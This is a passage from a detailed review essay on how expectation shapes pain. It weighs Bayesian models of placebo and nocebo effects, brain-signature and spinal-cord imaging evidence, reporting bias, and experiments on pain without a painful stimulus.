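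Bayes's rule can explain some of the difference. Despite the careful calibration, the training raised pain by more than it lowered it, so volunteers had reason to expect a bigger change for the worse. If both expectations were equally precise, the nocebo effect should be about 1.4 times as large as the placebo effect. It was 2.7 times as large on day 1 and about twice as large on day 8. Kunkel and colleagues also found that the nocebo effect remained stronger after they adjusted for the difference in training.

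The volunteers' own reports don't support one possible defense of the inferential view, that expectations of harm are more precise and so carry more weight. Before both tests, the volunteers expected more relief than worsening, and those who expected a larger effect did not reliably experience one. The expectations that matter may be unconscious, in which case researchers need another way to measure them.

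Kunkel and colleagues suggest that evolution favoured a "better-safe-than-sorry" strategy. One way to add this to the theory is to treat underestimating a threat as worse than overestimating it. Bayes's rule gives a probability for each possible threat level but doesn't determine which level the brain should settle on. Suppose that underestimating the threat is three times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount. The best choice is then the level that has a 75% chance of being at least as high as the true threat. For a posterior centred on 45 with an SD of 7, this is about 50.

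Unequal penalties for overestimation and underestimation would explain why uncertainty might increase pain, because the safe estimate lies further above the posterior's centre when the posterior is wider. But this asymmetry doesn't by itself explain why nocebo effects are larger than placebo effects. If the posterior is equally wide in the relief, worsening and comparison conditions, choosing the safe estimate adds the same 5 points to all three. These points cancel out when researchers compare conditions to measure placebo and nocebo effects.

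The theory therefore needs a more specific assumption. Mistakes might have worse consequences when the expected harm is greater, or people might learn more readily from bad experiences than from good ones. In Kunkel's experiment, pain ratings in the nocebo condition rose gradually during training, which may reflect faster learning. But the rise could also have occurred because repeated strong heat made the skin more sensitive, and the trend was barely significant.

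Threatening information can also reduce the benefit of reassurance. In *Negative expectations interfere with the analgesic effect of safety cues*, a cue for mild pain lowered pain ratings less when it followed a cue for severe pain. A weighted average would give the same result if the earlier cue kept some of its weight, so explaining this finding doesn't require a special role for threat.

### Can any result refute the theory?

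Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, argues that Bayesian theories of the brain are so flexible that they can fit almost any result. Researchers rarely measure a prior directly, he writes, often choose one that fits the data they already have, and can describe almost any unexpected brain response as a prediction error. He also accuses supporters of presenting Bayes's rule as the brain's mechanism but treating it as a useful description when critics ask how neurons carry out the calculations. Among earlier critics, Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès argued that behaviour can look Bayesian without the brain doing any Bayesian calculations.

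Pain research provides some support for this charge. A more precise expectation best explained how control changed pain ratings, while a higher expected intensity best explained the effect of an expected delay. Both explanations are Bayesian, but nobody had derived from Bayes's rule in advance which one would apply.

*EEG Correlates of the Influence of Somatosensory Input, Expectations and Trait-Like Bias* (Delgado-Sanchez, Charalambous and colleagues, 2025) uses an even more flexible model. The researchers showed 63 volunteers two numbers, each with a 50% chance of being the strength of the next shock. In the model, a wider gap between the numbers can raise or lower the pain a person expects, depending on a parameter estimated from that person's ratings. The model can therefore fit both people who feel more pain when they are uncertain and people who feel less. This flexibility is useful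 for measuring differences between people, which was the purpose of the study, but it would make the model a poor test of Bayes's rule.

Defenders can reply that Bayes's rule is a framework and that only specific models built on it make testable predictions. Newton's second law likewise can't predict a planet's path until someone specifies the forces acting on it, and few people would call the law empty for that reason. Mangalam himself accepts that researchers can derive specific predictions from the mathematics.

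This is a good reply when researchers specify the expectation and the signal independently of the ratings they want to explain. It is less convincing when they estimate the expectation from those same ratings. Habermann and Büchel, for example, mainly compared two Bayesian models, so one of them was likely to win. Their other models left out the pull of expectation on unannounced heat, and any theory with such a pull would probably have beaten those models.

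Some of the experiments could more easily have contradicted the theory. Grahl and colleagues would have had evidence against Bayes's rule if variable relief had produced a larger placebo effect than steady relief. Geuter and colleagues could have found that activity in the anterior insula depends only on the heat, as it does in the posterior insula. Both experiments came from Büchel's laboratory in Hamburg, which had also proposed the theory, so replications by other groups would be especially valuable. However, the laboratory also published the result on expected delays, which its precision hypothesis does not explain.

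The cue for severe pain is still the best test in principle, because Bayes's rule predicts that uncertainty will reduce pain in that case. The evidence on this is weak and mixed. Not knowing the level slightly reduced the pain of strong heat in one of Habermann and Büchel's studies but not in the other. Botvinik-Nezer's estimate was in the predicted direction but could be due to chance, and Li's ratings were in the opposite direction. A stronger experiment would first measure how variable each person's signal and expectations are, then use the formula to predict the person's ratings after precise and vague cues for severe pain, without adjusting the formula to fit those ratings.

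## Whether expectation changes the feeling, its evaluation or the report

When the volunteer with the cream rates her pain 45 instead of 60, her expectation may have weakened the signal in her spinal cord, made the same signal hurt less, or changed only the number she chose. Most of the experiments on Bayes's rule can't show which of these happened, because their main measure was the rating.

On the evaluative view, expectation has little effect on nociceptive processing and acts mainly on the emotional appraisal of pain or on decisions about it. These two effects differ because the IASP definition makes unpleasantness part of pain. The volunteer's pain has therefore changed if it bothers her less, but not if she only picks a lower number.

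### Two patterns of brain activity

Because no brain region processes only pain, researchers also look for patterns across the whole brain. The best-tested pattern is the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), which gives each small volume of the brain a weight. To score a scan, researchers multiply the activity in each volume by its weight and add up the results. The score rises with the strength of a painful stimulus but barely responds to harmless touch or other unpleasant events.

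Researchers trained a second pattern, the Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature (SIIPS), on scans and pain ratings from 137 people to predict the variation in ratings that the stimulus and the NPS could not explain. It includes parts of the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the nucleus accumbens. A placebo that reduces nociception should lower the NPS response, whereas one that acts only at a later stage should lower the SIIPS response and leave the NPS response unchanged.

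In *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature*, Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) scored brain scans of 603 healthy people from 20 placebo studies for the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS). Within each study, the painful stimulus was equally strong with and without the placebo. Painful stimulation raised the NPS in 95% of participants, so the measure worked. Placebos lowered pain ratings by a moderate amount (Hedges' *g* = 0.66, an effect size close to Cohen's *d*) but barely lowered the NPS (*g* = 0.08). Even among the people in each study who reported the most relief, the effect on the NPS was small (*g* = 0.22).

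### A sham cream and 392 people

The best evidence for the evaluative view comes from a single large experiment, reported in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* (Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put the same inert cream on different patches of skin, calling it "Prodicaine, an effective pain-relieving drug" on one and a control cream on the other. During training, participants saw lower ratings for the Prodicaine site, supposedly from earlier participants, and then felt heat there that the researchers had secretly turned down. In the scanner, the stimuli were equally strong at both sites and included painful pressure as well as heat, although the training had used only heat.

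Prodicaine lowered ratings of heat (*d* = 0.53) and of pressure (*d* = 0.34). It had no significant effect on the NPS for heat (*d* = 0.04) or pressure (*d* = −0.02, a tiny increase). A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by odds of 23 to 1 for heat and 28 to 1 for pressure. The SIIPS did fall, by 0.19 for heat and 0.15 for pressure.

The fall in the SIIPS may look small next to the fall in ratings partly because *d* also depends on how noisy a measure is. Comparing the cream's effect with that of a real change in the stimulus is more informative. The table gives both effects for each measure, in standardised units.

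| | Hottest vs mildest heat | Prodicaine vs control, heat | Strongest vs weakest pressure | Prodicaine vs control, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | +0.41 | −0.36 | +0.20 | −0.24 |
| NPS | +0.25 | −0.03, not significant | +0.16 | +0.01, not significant |
| SIIPS | +0.18 | −0.13 | +0.19 | −0.11 |

Prodicaine lowered heat ratings by nearly as much as turning the heat down from 47.5°C to 46.5°C. If it had worked by reducing nociception, as a cooler probe does, the NPS should have fallen by about 0.21. It fell by only 0.03, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is a fall of 0.10. Assuming that the NPS falls in proportion to the ratings, the best estimate is that reduced nociception explains about a seventh of the relief, and it probably explains no more than half. On the same reasoning, the SIIPS should have fallen by 0.16 for heat. It fell by most of that amount,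 and by about half of the expected amount for pressure.

The SIIPS result warrants some caution, though, because the SIIPS rose with the strength of the stimulus even though it is meant to be independent of stimulus intensity. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have done less to show that it is specific to pain.

The researchers also examined seven brain regions associated with nociception. Prodicaine did not change activity in any of them during heat, but six were more active during pressure when people thought they had a painkiller. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues suggest that these increases were prediction errors, because the expected relief did not come. However, the training had used heat, so people had at least as much reason to expect relief from heat, and heat should have produced these errors too. Alternatively, threat may normally suppress nociception,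 and the cream may have made the pressure less threatening. Nobody had predicted the increases, and both explanations need a separate test.

Two features of the experiment may have hidden an effect on nociception. Most of the pain was below what participants would call moderate, and the brain may use its descending controls more when pain is severe. The researchers also stimulated hairless skin on the fingers, which lacks one type of Aδ fibre.

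People who reported more relief also tended to show a larger fall in the NPS. Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, found something similar when they searched the whole brain in the 603-person data set. Average reductions were small (*g* below 0.2), but people who reported more relief tended to have lower activity in the thalamus and the insula, among other areas. Perhaps placebos reduce nociception in some people. But the correlation could also come from differences in sensitivity between skin sites. If a person's Prodicaine site happens to be less sensitive than the control site, both the rating and the NPS will be lower there, whatever the person expects. Such differences cancel out in a group average but still produce a correlation across people.

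Results from patients are similar for the NPS but not for the SIIPS. *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* describes two trials in people with knee osteoarthritis. Pressing on the painful knee raised both scores. The anti-inflammatory drug naproxen affected the NPS, but placebo lowered neither score, whether given once or for 120 days.

### Expectation in the spinal cord

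If expectation weakens the signal in the spinal cord, it acts before any evaluation can begin. Eippert, Finsterbusch and colleagues (2009) reported such weakening in *Direct Evidence for Spinal Cord Involvement in Placebo Analgesia*. They told 15 men that a cream contained the local anaesthetic lidocaine, and during training they secretly lowered the heat on the treated skin from a level calibrated to a pain rating of 80 to one calibrated to 40. In the test, they applied heat at the level calibrated to 60 to both the treated and the control skin. The 13 men with usable scans rated their pain 52 on the treated skin and 71 on the control skin. The spinal cord's dorsal horn also responded less to heat on the treated skin (*p* = 0.046).

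That *p*-value matches a test for a decrease only. This is defensible because Eippert and colleagues had predicted a decrease, but a test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.09. They did not measure responses to harmless stimuli, so they could not say whether the effect was specific to nociception. They also saw a response on the opposite side of the spinal cord under placebo and did not explain it in their supplement.

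Geuter and Büchel found the reverse effect with a nocebo treatment in 2013. According to their abstract, which Bownds (2013) quotes in *Nocebo pain facilitation occurs at spinal cord level*, the part of the spinal cord that responded to the nocebo overlapped with the part that responded to pain. In 2017 Tinnermann and others scanned the brain and spinal cord together in 49 people who believed an inert cream could make their skin more sensitive to pain. The nocebo effect was stronger in those who thought the cream was expensive. The price also changed how activity in the prefrontal cortex, brainstem and spinal cord varied together, which is hard to explain if expectation affects only the final rating.

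Few groups scan the spinal cord because it is difficult. *Harnessing the power of endogenous pain control mechanisms for novel therapeutics* lists the main obstacles: the cord is small, the magnetic field around it is uneven, and heartbeat and breathing disturb the images. In Live Science's *How Fake Treatments Reduce Real Pain*, Eippert defended his sample of 15 people as a good size for an imaging study, adding that the placebo effect is robust and that the statistics accounted for the number of participants. The statistics do limit the risk of a false positive, but a robust effect on ratings doesn't imply a robust effect in the spinal cord. Small studies that reach significance also tend to overestimate the size of the effect.

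All three spinal studies came from Büchel's laboratory, so they are not independent replications. Thomaidou, Peerdeman and colleagues (2021), in *How Negative Experience Influences the Brain*, reviewed 22 papers on nocebo effects. They concluded that nocebo treatments amplify pain signals in the spinal cord, but that the field's findings were diverse and lacked replication. In one EEG study they describe, a nocebo cream increased slow alpha waves, but the increase was associated with worrying about pain, not with higher pain ratings.

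The large brain studies limit how much this work can explain, though they can't directly contradict it because they did not scan the spinal cord. A signal weakened in the cord should still be weaker when it reaches the brain, and weaker signals lower the NPS. An NPS reduction of 0.08 is consistent with a slight effect in the cord. An effect large enough to lower ratings by 26%, as in Eippert's experiment, should have shown up clearly, unless that experiment differed in some important way. It may have, since the heat lasted 20 seconds and hurt much more than the stimuli in the 2024 study.

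### When the nociceptive signature does change

*Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain* tested both sounds and a sham painkilling cream in 40 volunteers. A sound that signalled strong pain raised the NPS during medium heat, compared with a sound that signalled weak pain. The cream left the NPS unchanged, but it also failed to relieve pain on average. With the cream, 21 volunteers reported less pain and 19 reported more, so the experiment gives little evidence on whether a cream that does relieve pain would change the NPS.

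The cue result counts against a general claim that expectation does not affect nociceptive processing. But it doesn't clearly show that expectation changes ratings through that processing, because the change in the NPS did not statistically explain the change in ratings. The cues also had no effect on the SIIPS, which should have responded if it captures the influence of expectation in general. The brain may handle a warning about the next few seconds differently from a belief about a treatment.

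How people acquire the expectation may also matter. In *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo*, Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 16 of the 20 studies in the earlier pool. Experimenters in all 16 told participants that a treatment would help, and in eleven they also conditioned participants by secretly reducing the stimulus during training. Relief averaged 12.2 points out of 100 in those eleven studies and 9.2 in the five that used words alone.

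With conditioning, people who reported more relief tended to have a larger fall in the NPS (*r* = 0.19). With words alone, the link was weaker and not significant (*r* = 0.10). Only conditioning clearly reduced activity in the primary somatosensory cortex and the middle and posterior insula. Spisak and colleagues note that the evidence for spinal cord effects and opioid release also comes only from studies with conditioning. They suggest that first-hand experience of relief creates a more precise expectation than words do, so Bayes's rule would give that expectation more weight. In line with this, relief varied less between people with conditioning.

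This is the best argument against a purely evaluative view of placebos, but it is not a strong one. The difference between the two correlations had a *p*-value of 0.034, which matches a one-tailed test; a two-tailed test would give about 0.07. The studies being compared also differed in other ways. And the 2024 experiment used both words and conditioning, in nearly as many people as all 16 studies together, without lowering the average NPS.

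### Bias in the ratings

The NPS would also stay the same if the volunteers' pain had not changed. A volunteer who has been told by a person in a white coat that the cream is an extremely effective painkiller may report less pain because she doesn't want to spoil the experiment. Psychologists call such pressures *demand characteristics*. Even an honest volunteer who can't decide whether the heat was a 50 or a 60 may choose 50 because she is thinking of the cream. Participants usually give their rating some seconds after the heat has stopped, so she may also be relying on a memory that her expectation has already altered.

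Researchers can't remove this problem by hiding the treatment, because a placebo works only if people think they are being treated. So Zunhammer and colleagues judged the ratings in the 20 studies they analysed to be at high risk of bias. The NPS scores were at low risk, because they don't depend on self-report and nobody had calculated them during the original studies.

Asking people to rate intensity and unpleasantness separately helps only a little. In the 2024 study, the two ratings were so closely correlated (median 0.96) that they can't show whether the cream changed the sensation or only how much people minded it. Signal detection analysis measures separately how well people discriminate between stimuli and how readily they call them painful, but it can't distinguish a placebo that makes every stimulus hurt a little less from one that makes people a little more reluctant to report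 pain.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that demand explains their results. The first is that the placebo effect on ratings was about as large as in earlier studies, which suggests that their participants were under no extra pressure. But participants in the earlier studies were under much the same pressure. The second reason is that the SIIPS fell, and fell no further in people who had expected more from the cream. This is more persuasive, because people can't easily adjust their brain activity to please an experimenter. Still, the developers trained the SIIPS to predict ratings, so it may include activity involved in deciding what to report. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues leave open whether the SIIPS reflects mere bias or something with lasting consequences.

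Other experiments control better for biased reporting. The opioid blocker naloxone weakens many placebo effects, and volunteers who report relief out of politeness have no obvious reason to stop when given a drug they can't detect. Spisak and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Schafer and others conditioned people over several days, then told them that the treatment was a placebo. The participants no longer expected relief but still reported it, and it is hard to see what they would have gained by pretending. Bias probably inflates most placebo effects on ratings and could fully account for some weak ones, but it doesn't explain these two results.

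### Can a belief change a pain?

Philosophers have a related dispute about *cognitive penetration*, the idea that a belief can change what a person perceives and not just what she concludes. Beliefs often don't change what people see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them.

Henry Shevlin and Phoebe Friesen argue in *Pain, placebo, and cognitive penetration* (2021) that some placebo effects are convincing cases of belief changing experience. They attribute this to distinctive features of pain and warn against drawing the same conclusion about perception in general. Laurenz Casser and Sam Clarke reply to such arguments in *Is pain modular?* (2023). They accept that the brain arrives at pain by inference, but think the inference is *modular*, meaning that it uses its own limited store of information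 and can't draw on the person's beliefs. They point out that pain is largely independent of judgement, so someone's back can hurt even when she is quite sure nothing is wrong with it.

One can therefore accept the inferential view and deny that beliefs affect pain, as long as the priors are not beliefs. Schafer's participants, for example, believed that the treatment was inert, but several days of conditioning had apparently left them with a prior that their new belief couldn't correct. On Casser and Clarke's account, conditioning might train the module directly.

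Relief from words alone is a better test, since a sentence has no effect on someone who doesn't understand it. The 9.2 points of relief in the five instruction-only studies therefore look like evidence for Shevlin and Friesen. But bias is also hardest to exclude when the treatment is only words. In the 2024 experiment, relief spread from heat to pressure, as if people had formed the general belief "this is a painkiller" and not just learned to link the cream with mild heat. Yet people's expectations of how well Prodicaine would work predicted their relief from heat but not from pressure.

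The disagreement is partly about what counts as pain. Suppose the module produces the same burning sensation with and without the cream, but the volunteer minds it less with the cream. A defender of modularity can say that her belief has changed only her reaction to the sensation. But most people would say that a burn hurts less if it bothers them less, which fits the IASP definition of pain as both a sensory and an emotional experience.

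### Suppression or integration

Büchel and colleagues proposed that expectation acts at every level of the pain system, down to the dorsal horn. Zamfira and colleagues also hold that expectations of relief or harm strongly influence lower-level nociceptive processing. The brain scans are strong evidence against one reading of these claims, that placebos relieve pain mainly by suppressing the signal early on, at least for brief and fairly mild pain in healthy people. The spinal studies make some early suppression likely, perhaps more after conditioning or when pain is severe, but so far they don't show that it produces most of the relief.

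Bayes's rule doesn't specify where in the brain the averaging happens. A signal of 60 could pass unchanged through the spinal cord, the thalamus and the posterior insula, and be averaged with the expectation of 30 only at a later stage. The volunteer would still feel 45. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues mention an advantage of this arrangement. If expectations altered the incoming signal, the brain would lose the errors it needs to learn that the cream is useless. The data are consistent with this version of the inferential view, but they don't favour it over the idea that a placebo just makes people mind pain less, because the fall in the SIIPS fits both.

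Predictive coding at the lower levels is harder to judge, because the steady NPS neither refutes nor supports it. Opposite changes in predictions and errors can cancel out in a scan, as Büchel and colleagues noted, and a region unaffected by expectation would look the same.

Researchers built the NPS to track the pain that a stimulus causes in healthy volunteers, so it may miss pain that has little to do with any current stimulus. A low score would not show that someone's phantom limb doesn't hurt. For the same reason, the 2024 result shows that a sham cream left nociception almost unchanged, but it doesn't show that people's pain was unchanged.

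## Whether people can feel pain with no painful stimulus

In the experiments with sham creams and warning cues, participants nearly always received heat, pressure or a shock. A strict bottom-up view can accommodate those results, but it would be hard to explain on that view how someone could feel pain while no nociceptive signal reached the brain. Several research groups have tried to approximate this situation by leading people to expect pain from something harmless, or from nothing at all.

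Some participants then report pain. They may have felt it, said what the experimenter seemed to want, or noticed an ordinary sensation, such as a tight scalp, and blamed it on the experiment. The last explanation can fit the inferential view, on which Sarah's expectation of illness could turn the mild stitches from her run for the bus into real pain. But a misread stitch starts with a signal from the body, so it can't show that the brain can produce pain without one.

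### Touches that people rate as painful

Colloca, Sigaudo and Benedetti (2008), in *The role of learning in nocebo and placebo effects*, gave healthy volunteers weak electrical pulses, some of which normally feel like a touch and others like slight pain. After the researchers warned them that the pain would increase, the volunteers rated the touch-like pulses as painful and the slightly painful ones as strongly painful. The first result is the standard example of nocebo allodynia.

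The rating scale ran from 0, for "tactile", to 10, for the worst pain imaginable. It had no rating for touch that felt sharper or stronger than usual but didn't hurt, so volunteers who noticed such a difference could report it only as pain. Some of the reported allodynia may therefore have been intense touch. A scale with a marked pain threshold partway along would have separated the two. Geuter's volunteers, who only had to say whether heat was painful, seldom called warmth painful, even after a cue for pain.

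Some of Colloca's volunteers also went through conditioning, in which one visual cue came with pain and another did not. The effects were similar to those of the warning alone. Placebo effects usually grow with such training, so Colloca, Sigaudo and Benedetti conclude that learning matters less when people expect harm. Perhaps a verbal warning is enough by itself, which would make sense if the brain errs towards expecting harm. The same result would appear if the volunteers were partly repeating what they had heard. Learning does seem to affect how long the responses last. In 2010, Colloca and others compared one session of conditioning with four, and found that both nocebo and placebo responses lasted longer after four.

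Even if the touches really did hurt, a defender of the bottom-up view can still explain the pain as amplified input. The pulses excited nerve fibres, and a warning acting through the descending pathway might briefly upset the balance in the dorsal horn, as inflammation does, so that the spinal cord amplifies the signals from those fibres. This explanation requires at least some input from the nerves, which the touches provided.

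### The nail in the boot

A famous story about pain without injury comes from a 1995 case report in the British Medical Journal, reprinted in Mind Hacks' *hard as nails* (2010). A 29-year-old builder jumped down onto a 15-centimetre nail, which went through his boot. The smallest movement of the nail hurt, so hospital staff sedated him with midazolam and fentanyl, a strong opioid, and pulled the nail out from below. When they removed the boot, they found that the nail had passed between his toes without injuring his foot.

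The case report can't show that the builder's pain was "entirely psychological", as Mind Hacks calls it. A nail wedged between two toes presses on them whenever it moves, and nociceptors respond to strong pressure even when it doesn't break the skin. Fright may have made a modest pain terrible, but both views of pain are consistent with that. His sudden recovery isn't much evidence either, because he already had a powerful painkiller in his blood by the time anyone saw his toes, and nobody can say how much seeing them helped.

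The man in Boing Boing's *Man experiences intense pain from nail that slid between his toes* (2010) had no experimenter to please, although one reader suspected that he wanted the drugs. Another reader said he had been in agony until he took off his shoe and found no injury, and a third said he had felt nothing from a nail through his foot until he looked down.

Noigroup's *A Tale of Two Nails* pairs the builder's story with one that fits the inferential view less well. As a teenager, its writer jumped off a wall onto a 15-centimetre nail, which went through the middle of his foot. He knew the nail was there, since he decided it shouldn't stay in, but at first he felt no pain. Supporters of the inferential view may be right that his brain was dealing with something more urgent, but an explanation that fits both his lack of pain and the builder's pain has not predicted either.

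### A current that did not exist

In *Nocebo*, Schweiger and Parducci (1981) used equipment that delivered no current and told 34 college students that an electric current was passing through their heads. More than two-thirds of the students reported mild headaches. It made no apparent difference whether the instructions stressed the headache or mentioned it only as a possible side effect of a perceptual task.

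Headaches are common, however, so some people will report one if asked. Bayer, Baer and Early (1991), in *Situational and psychophysiological factors in psychologically induced pain*, therefore added a comparison group. They connected volunteers to a sham stimulator and said that its current could cause a headache. Half of these volunteers reported pain, compared with 25% of the comparison group, whom the researchers asked to report pain without connecting them to anything.

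Church, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, distinguish a nocebo response from a nocebo effect, much as Benedetti does for placebos. In these terms the 50% is a response, and the best estimate of the effect is the difference of 25 percentage points. Even that may be too high, because the connected volunteers received not only a suggestion but also electrodes on the head, which can press, itch or pull. A stricter comparison would use the same electrodes and tell people truthfully that the machine was off.

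Bayer, Baer and Early tried to address dishonest and careless reports. One group took part in a procedure designed to reduce deliberate deception, and another first experienced real pain to use as a reference point. Neither group reported pain significantly less often or less intensely than volunteers who had only heard the suggestion. This makes lying less likely, though failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. People can also be swayed by an experimenter's expectations without lying.

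The volunteers' ratings also rose as the researchers turned up the stimulator. The dial controlled nothing, so its setting could affect the ratings only through what the volunteers saw or heard. This shows how closely the reports followed the situation, but either imagined pain or a wish to cooperate would produce the same pattern. The people who reported pain also sweated less in response to tones that signalled them to get ready for a reaction-time task. Bayer, Baer and Early interpret this as a sign that they were paying less attention to the tones. One guess is that they were paying attention to their heads, where a person who searches for long enough will usually find some sensation.

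A follow-up, *Anxiety in experimentally induced somatoform symptoms* (1993), tested an older psychiatric idea that people who are unaware of their anxiety experience it as a bodily symptom. If so, asking them to rate their anxiety might make them aware of it and reduce the pain. The researchers repeated the false-current procedure and asked one group to rate only pain, one to rate pain and anxiety, and one to rate pain and hunger. All three groups reported about the same amount of pain.

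Where people rated both pain and anxiety, the two rose together. The pain may therefore have come from muscle tension, since anxious people tense the muscles of the scalp and neck, and tense muscles can ache. In that case, the story about the current would have caused a real headache, but through nociceptors. This possibility is hard to exclude, which makes headache a poor symptom for testing whether the brain can produce pain on its own.

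### The same trick with chronic pain patients

Ciaramella, Paroli and Poli (2013), in *An Emerging Dimension in Psychosomatic Research*, tried a version of the sham stimulator on 86 patients at a pain clinic in Pisa. They attached an electrode above each eye and described the current as undetectable and "safe but often painful". Over 20 minutes they pretended to raise it in five steps, each time turning a handle, making a warning sound more intense and announcing the increase.

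Of the 86 patients, 37 (43%) reported pain. Ciaramella and colleagues counted a patient as a responder if any of 30 ratings, six at each of five steps, was above zero, so one slight twinge was enough. The ratings went up to 15, and 10 marked the point at which a person would want an aspirin.

The study had no comparison group without the supposed current. This matters even more here than it did with healthy volunteers, because all of these patients already had chronic pain and 16 of them had headaches. Responders also started with more pain than the others (8.1 against 7.0 out of 10), and with a limb in icy water they felt pain after an average of 15 seconds, compared with 27 for the rest. They may be more suggestible, or they may have had more pain to report. Pain ratings rose from step to step, but so did the time patients had spent sitting in front of a computer with electrodes on their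 foreheads, so a fair test would have mixed the order of the steps.

Church and colleagues list this study as showing a significant nocebo effect, but they class it as a single-group study, and by their own definition it shows only a nocebo response. The 43% lies between the 50% and 25% in Bayer's experiment, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of it the suggestion caused.

### Waiting for a pinprick

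A brief prick on the hand is easier to check for than a headache, because the person knows when to look for it. If pain has followed a signal often enough, the signal alone might come to produce the pain, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound. Clinicians widely accept this idea as an explanation of chronic pain, but there has been little evidence for it. In 1940 the psychologist Clarence Leuba reported that two of four people who had received painful stimuli paired with a signal under hypnosis later felt a prick when he presented the signal alone. A systematic review in 2015 found only three relevant studies, with inconclusive evidence.

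*In search of conditioned pain* (Kang, Van Ryckeghem and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments. Volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset in which they saw their own hands and an experimenter who tapped on or beside one hand with a blue or a yellow pen. Taps with one pen sometimes came with a real shock, either just strong enough to feel like a pinprick or 20% stronger, while taps with the other never did. During the test, 6 of every 16 taps with the shock-paired pen came with a shock. Volunteers said "yes" whenever they felt a shock, and the researchers counted how often they said it when there had been no shock.

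| Experiment | Volunteers with at least one false report | False reports, risky pen | False reports, safe pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen taps beside the hand | 6 of 23 | 8 of 920 taps (0.9%) | 6 of 1,472 taps (0.4%) |
| Pen taps on the hand | 10 of 28 | 16 of 1,120 taps (1.4%) | 6 of 1,792 taps (0.3%) |
| Pen taps on the hand and "will cause you pain" | 13 of 21 | 33 of 840 taps (3.9%) | 22 of 1,344 taps (1.6%) |

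False reports were clearly more common with the risky pen in the second experiment (about 4 times as common) and the third (about 2.4 times), but there was no reliable difference in the first. Kang and colleagues conclude that conditioned pain may exist but is probably rare.

They also acknowledge that the volunteers may just have been readier to say "yes" after the risky pen. The last row of the table shows that false reports for the safe pen were also more common when people were told that one pen would cause pain, which is some reason to think the instruction made them readier to report shocks in general. The volunteers also didn't rate the pain of each shock, so a "yes" doesn't establish that it hurt. They were definite about 25 of the 57 false reports after the risky pen and unsure of the other 32.

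Another explanation, based on Bayes's rule, doesn't require anyone to feel pain without a stimulus. Hands tingle now and then. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a faint tingle occurs on 3% of taps without a shock, and that a real shock feels like such a tingle half the time. After the risky pen, which brings a shock on 37.5% of taps, a tingle has a 91% chance of being a shock. After the safe pen, if the volunteer still allows a 1% chance of a shock, the chance is 14%. A sensible person would therefore say "yes" to the same tingle after the risky pen but not after the safe one.

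The more striking result is how rarely volunteers reported a shock that hadn't happened. In the first experiment, they rated their expectation of a shock after the risky pen at 6.4 out of 10 on average. Yet across all three experiments, 98% of the risky taps without a shock produced no report of one. A simple weighted average, which mixes a share of the expectation into every estimate, fits this badly. A model in which the brain chooses between "shock" and "no shock" fits better, because for someone with healthy nerves, feeling nothing at the moment of the tap is excellent evidence that nothing happened. On this reading, the volunteers' brains treated the missing signal as precise, which the inferential view allows.

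### Pain by hypnotic suggestion

Hypnosis has produced the most persuasive reports of pain without a painful stimulus. In 2004 Stuart Derbyshire and others scanned the brains of highly hypnotisable people selected for their ability to hallucinate pain. Matthew Whalley, one of the researchers, describes the experiment in *Hypnosis and pain research*. Each participant had a heat probe attached to one hand. In one condition the probe became painfully hot. In another, under hypnosis, the participants expected the same heat but the probe stayed off. In a third they only imagined the pain.

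The hypnotized participants reported pain of varying strength while the heat probe was off. The thalamus, insula, anterior cingulate cortex and prefrontal cortex were significantly active, as they were with real heat. When the same people imagined the pain, these regions showed very little activity. This is good evidence against the idea that people under hypnosis only imagine a pain and then describe it to please the researcher.

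The brain activity is weaker evidence that the participants felt pain, because the insula and cingulate cortex also respond to threats and unpleasant surprises. Participants who believed that the probe was about to burn them may have felt dread that those asked to imagine pain did not, which could account for some of the difference between hypnotic and imagined pain. A caption in The Scientist's *Approaching Pain's Layers through Hypnosis* also says that the primary somatosensory cortex was active only in the hypnotic condition. This is odd, because real heat should activate the region if hypnotically suggested heat does, and Koyama and colleagues did find it active with heat. The scans may have been too insensitive to detect this activity, so the presence or absence of activity in any single region should be interpreted cautiously.

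A year later, Raij, Numminen and colleagues, in *Brain correlates of subjective reality of physically and psychologically induced pain*, scanned 14 healthy, suggestible people. They produced pain with laser pulses to the skin or with hypnotic suggestion and asked the participants how real it seemed. Both kinds of pain activated the brain's pain circuitry. The laser activated the sensory parts of that circuitry more strongly, and the stronger that activity was, the more real the pain seemed.

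The participants rated suggested pain as less real, but it isn't clear why. They may have felt something faint and incomplete, closer to a vivid memory than to a burn. Or the pain may have felt much like any other while they knew, or half knew, that it came from a suggestion. On the IASP definition, an experience that resembles the pain of an injury is pain whatever its cause, so in the second case the low rating would be only weak evidence that they weren't in pain. Raij and colleagues suggest that suggested pain and pain from a physical stimulus may differ in sensation only by degree. If so, a person could not tell them apart by sensation alone and would need some other way of knowing where the pain came from.

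Raij and colleagues propose that the medial prefrontal cortex helps to keep track of whether pain comes from inside or outside. During suggested pain, activity there and in the neighbouring front part of the cingulate cortex was higher when the pain seemed more real. But the review *Hypnoanalgesia and the study of pain experience* reports that in Derbyshire's experiment, hypnotic pain came with reduced activity in part of this area, which it links to monitoring sensory information. The reduced activity could mean that hypnosis weakens this monitoring, making the pain seem to come from outside, but Raij's correlation suggests the opposite. Neither study was large or direct enough to settle the area's role.

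Both groups chose suggestible participants, which limits how far the results apply to other people. According to The Scientist, hypnosis appears to work well in as many as 15% of those tested. Whether the results generalize matters less than usual here, because a single person who felt pain without a signal would refute the strict bottom-up view. But choosing people who say they can hallucinate pain also favors people who are willing to report pain, whether or not they feel it.

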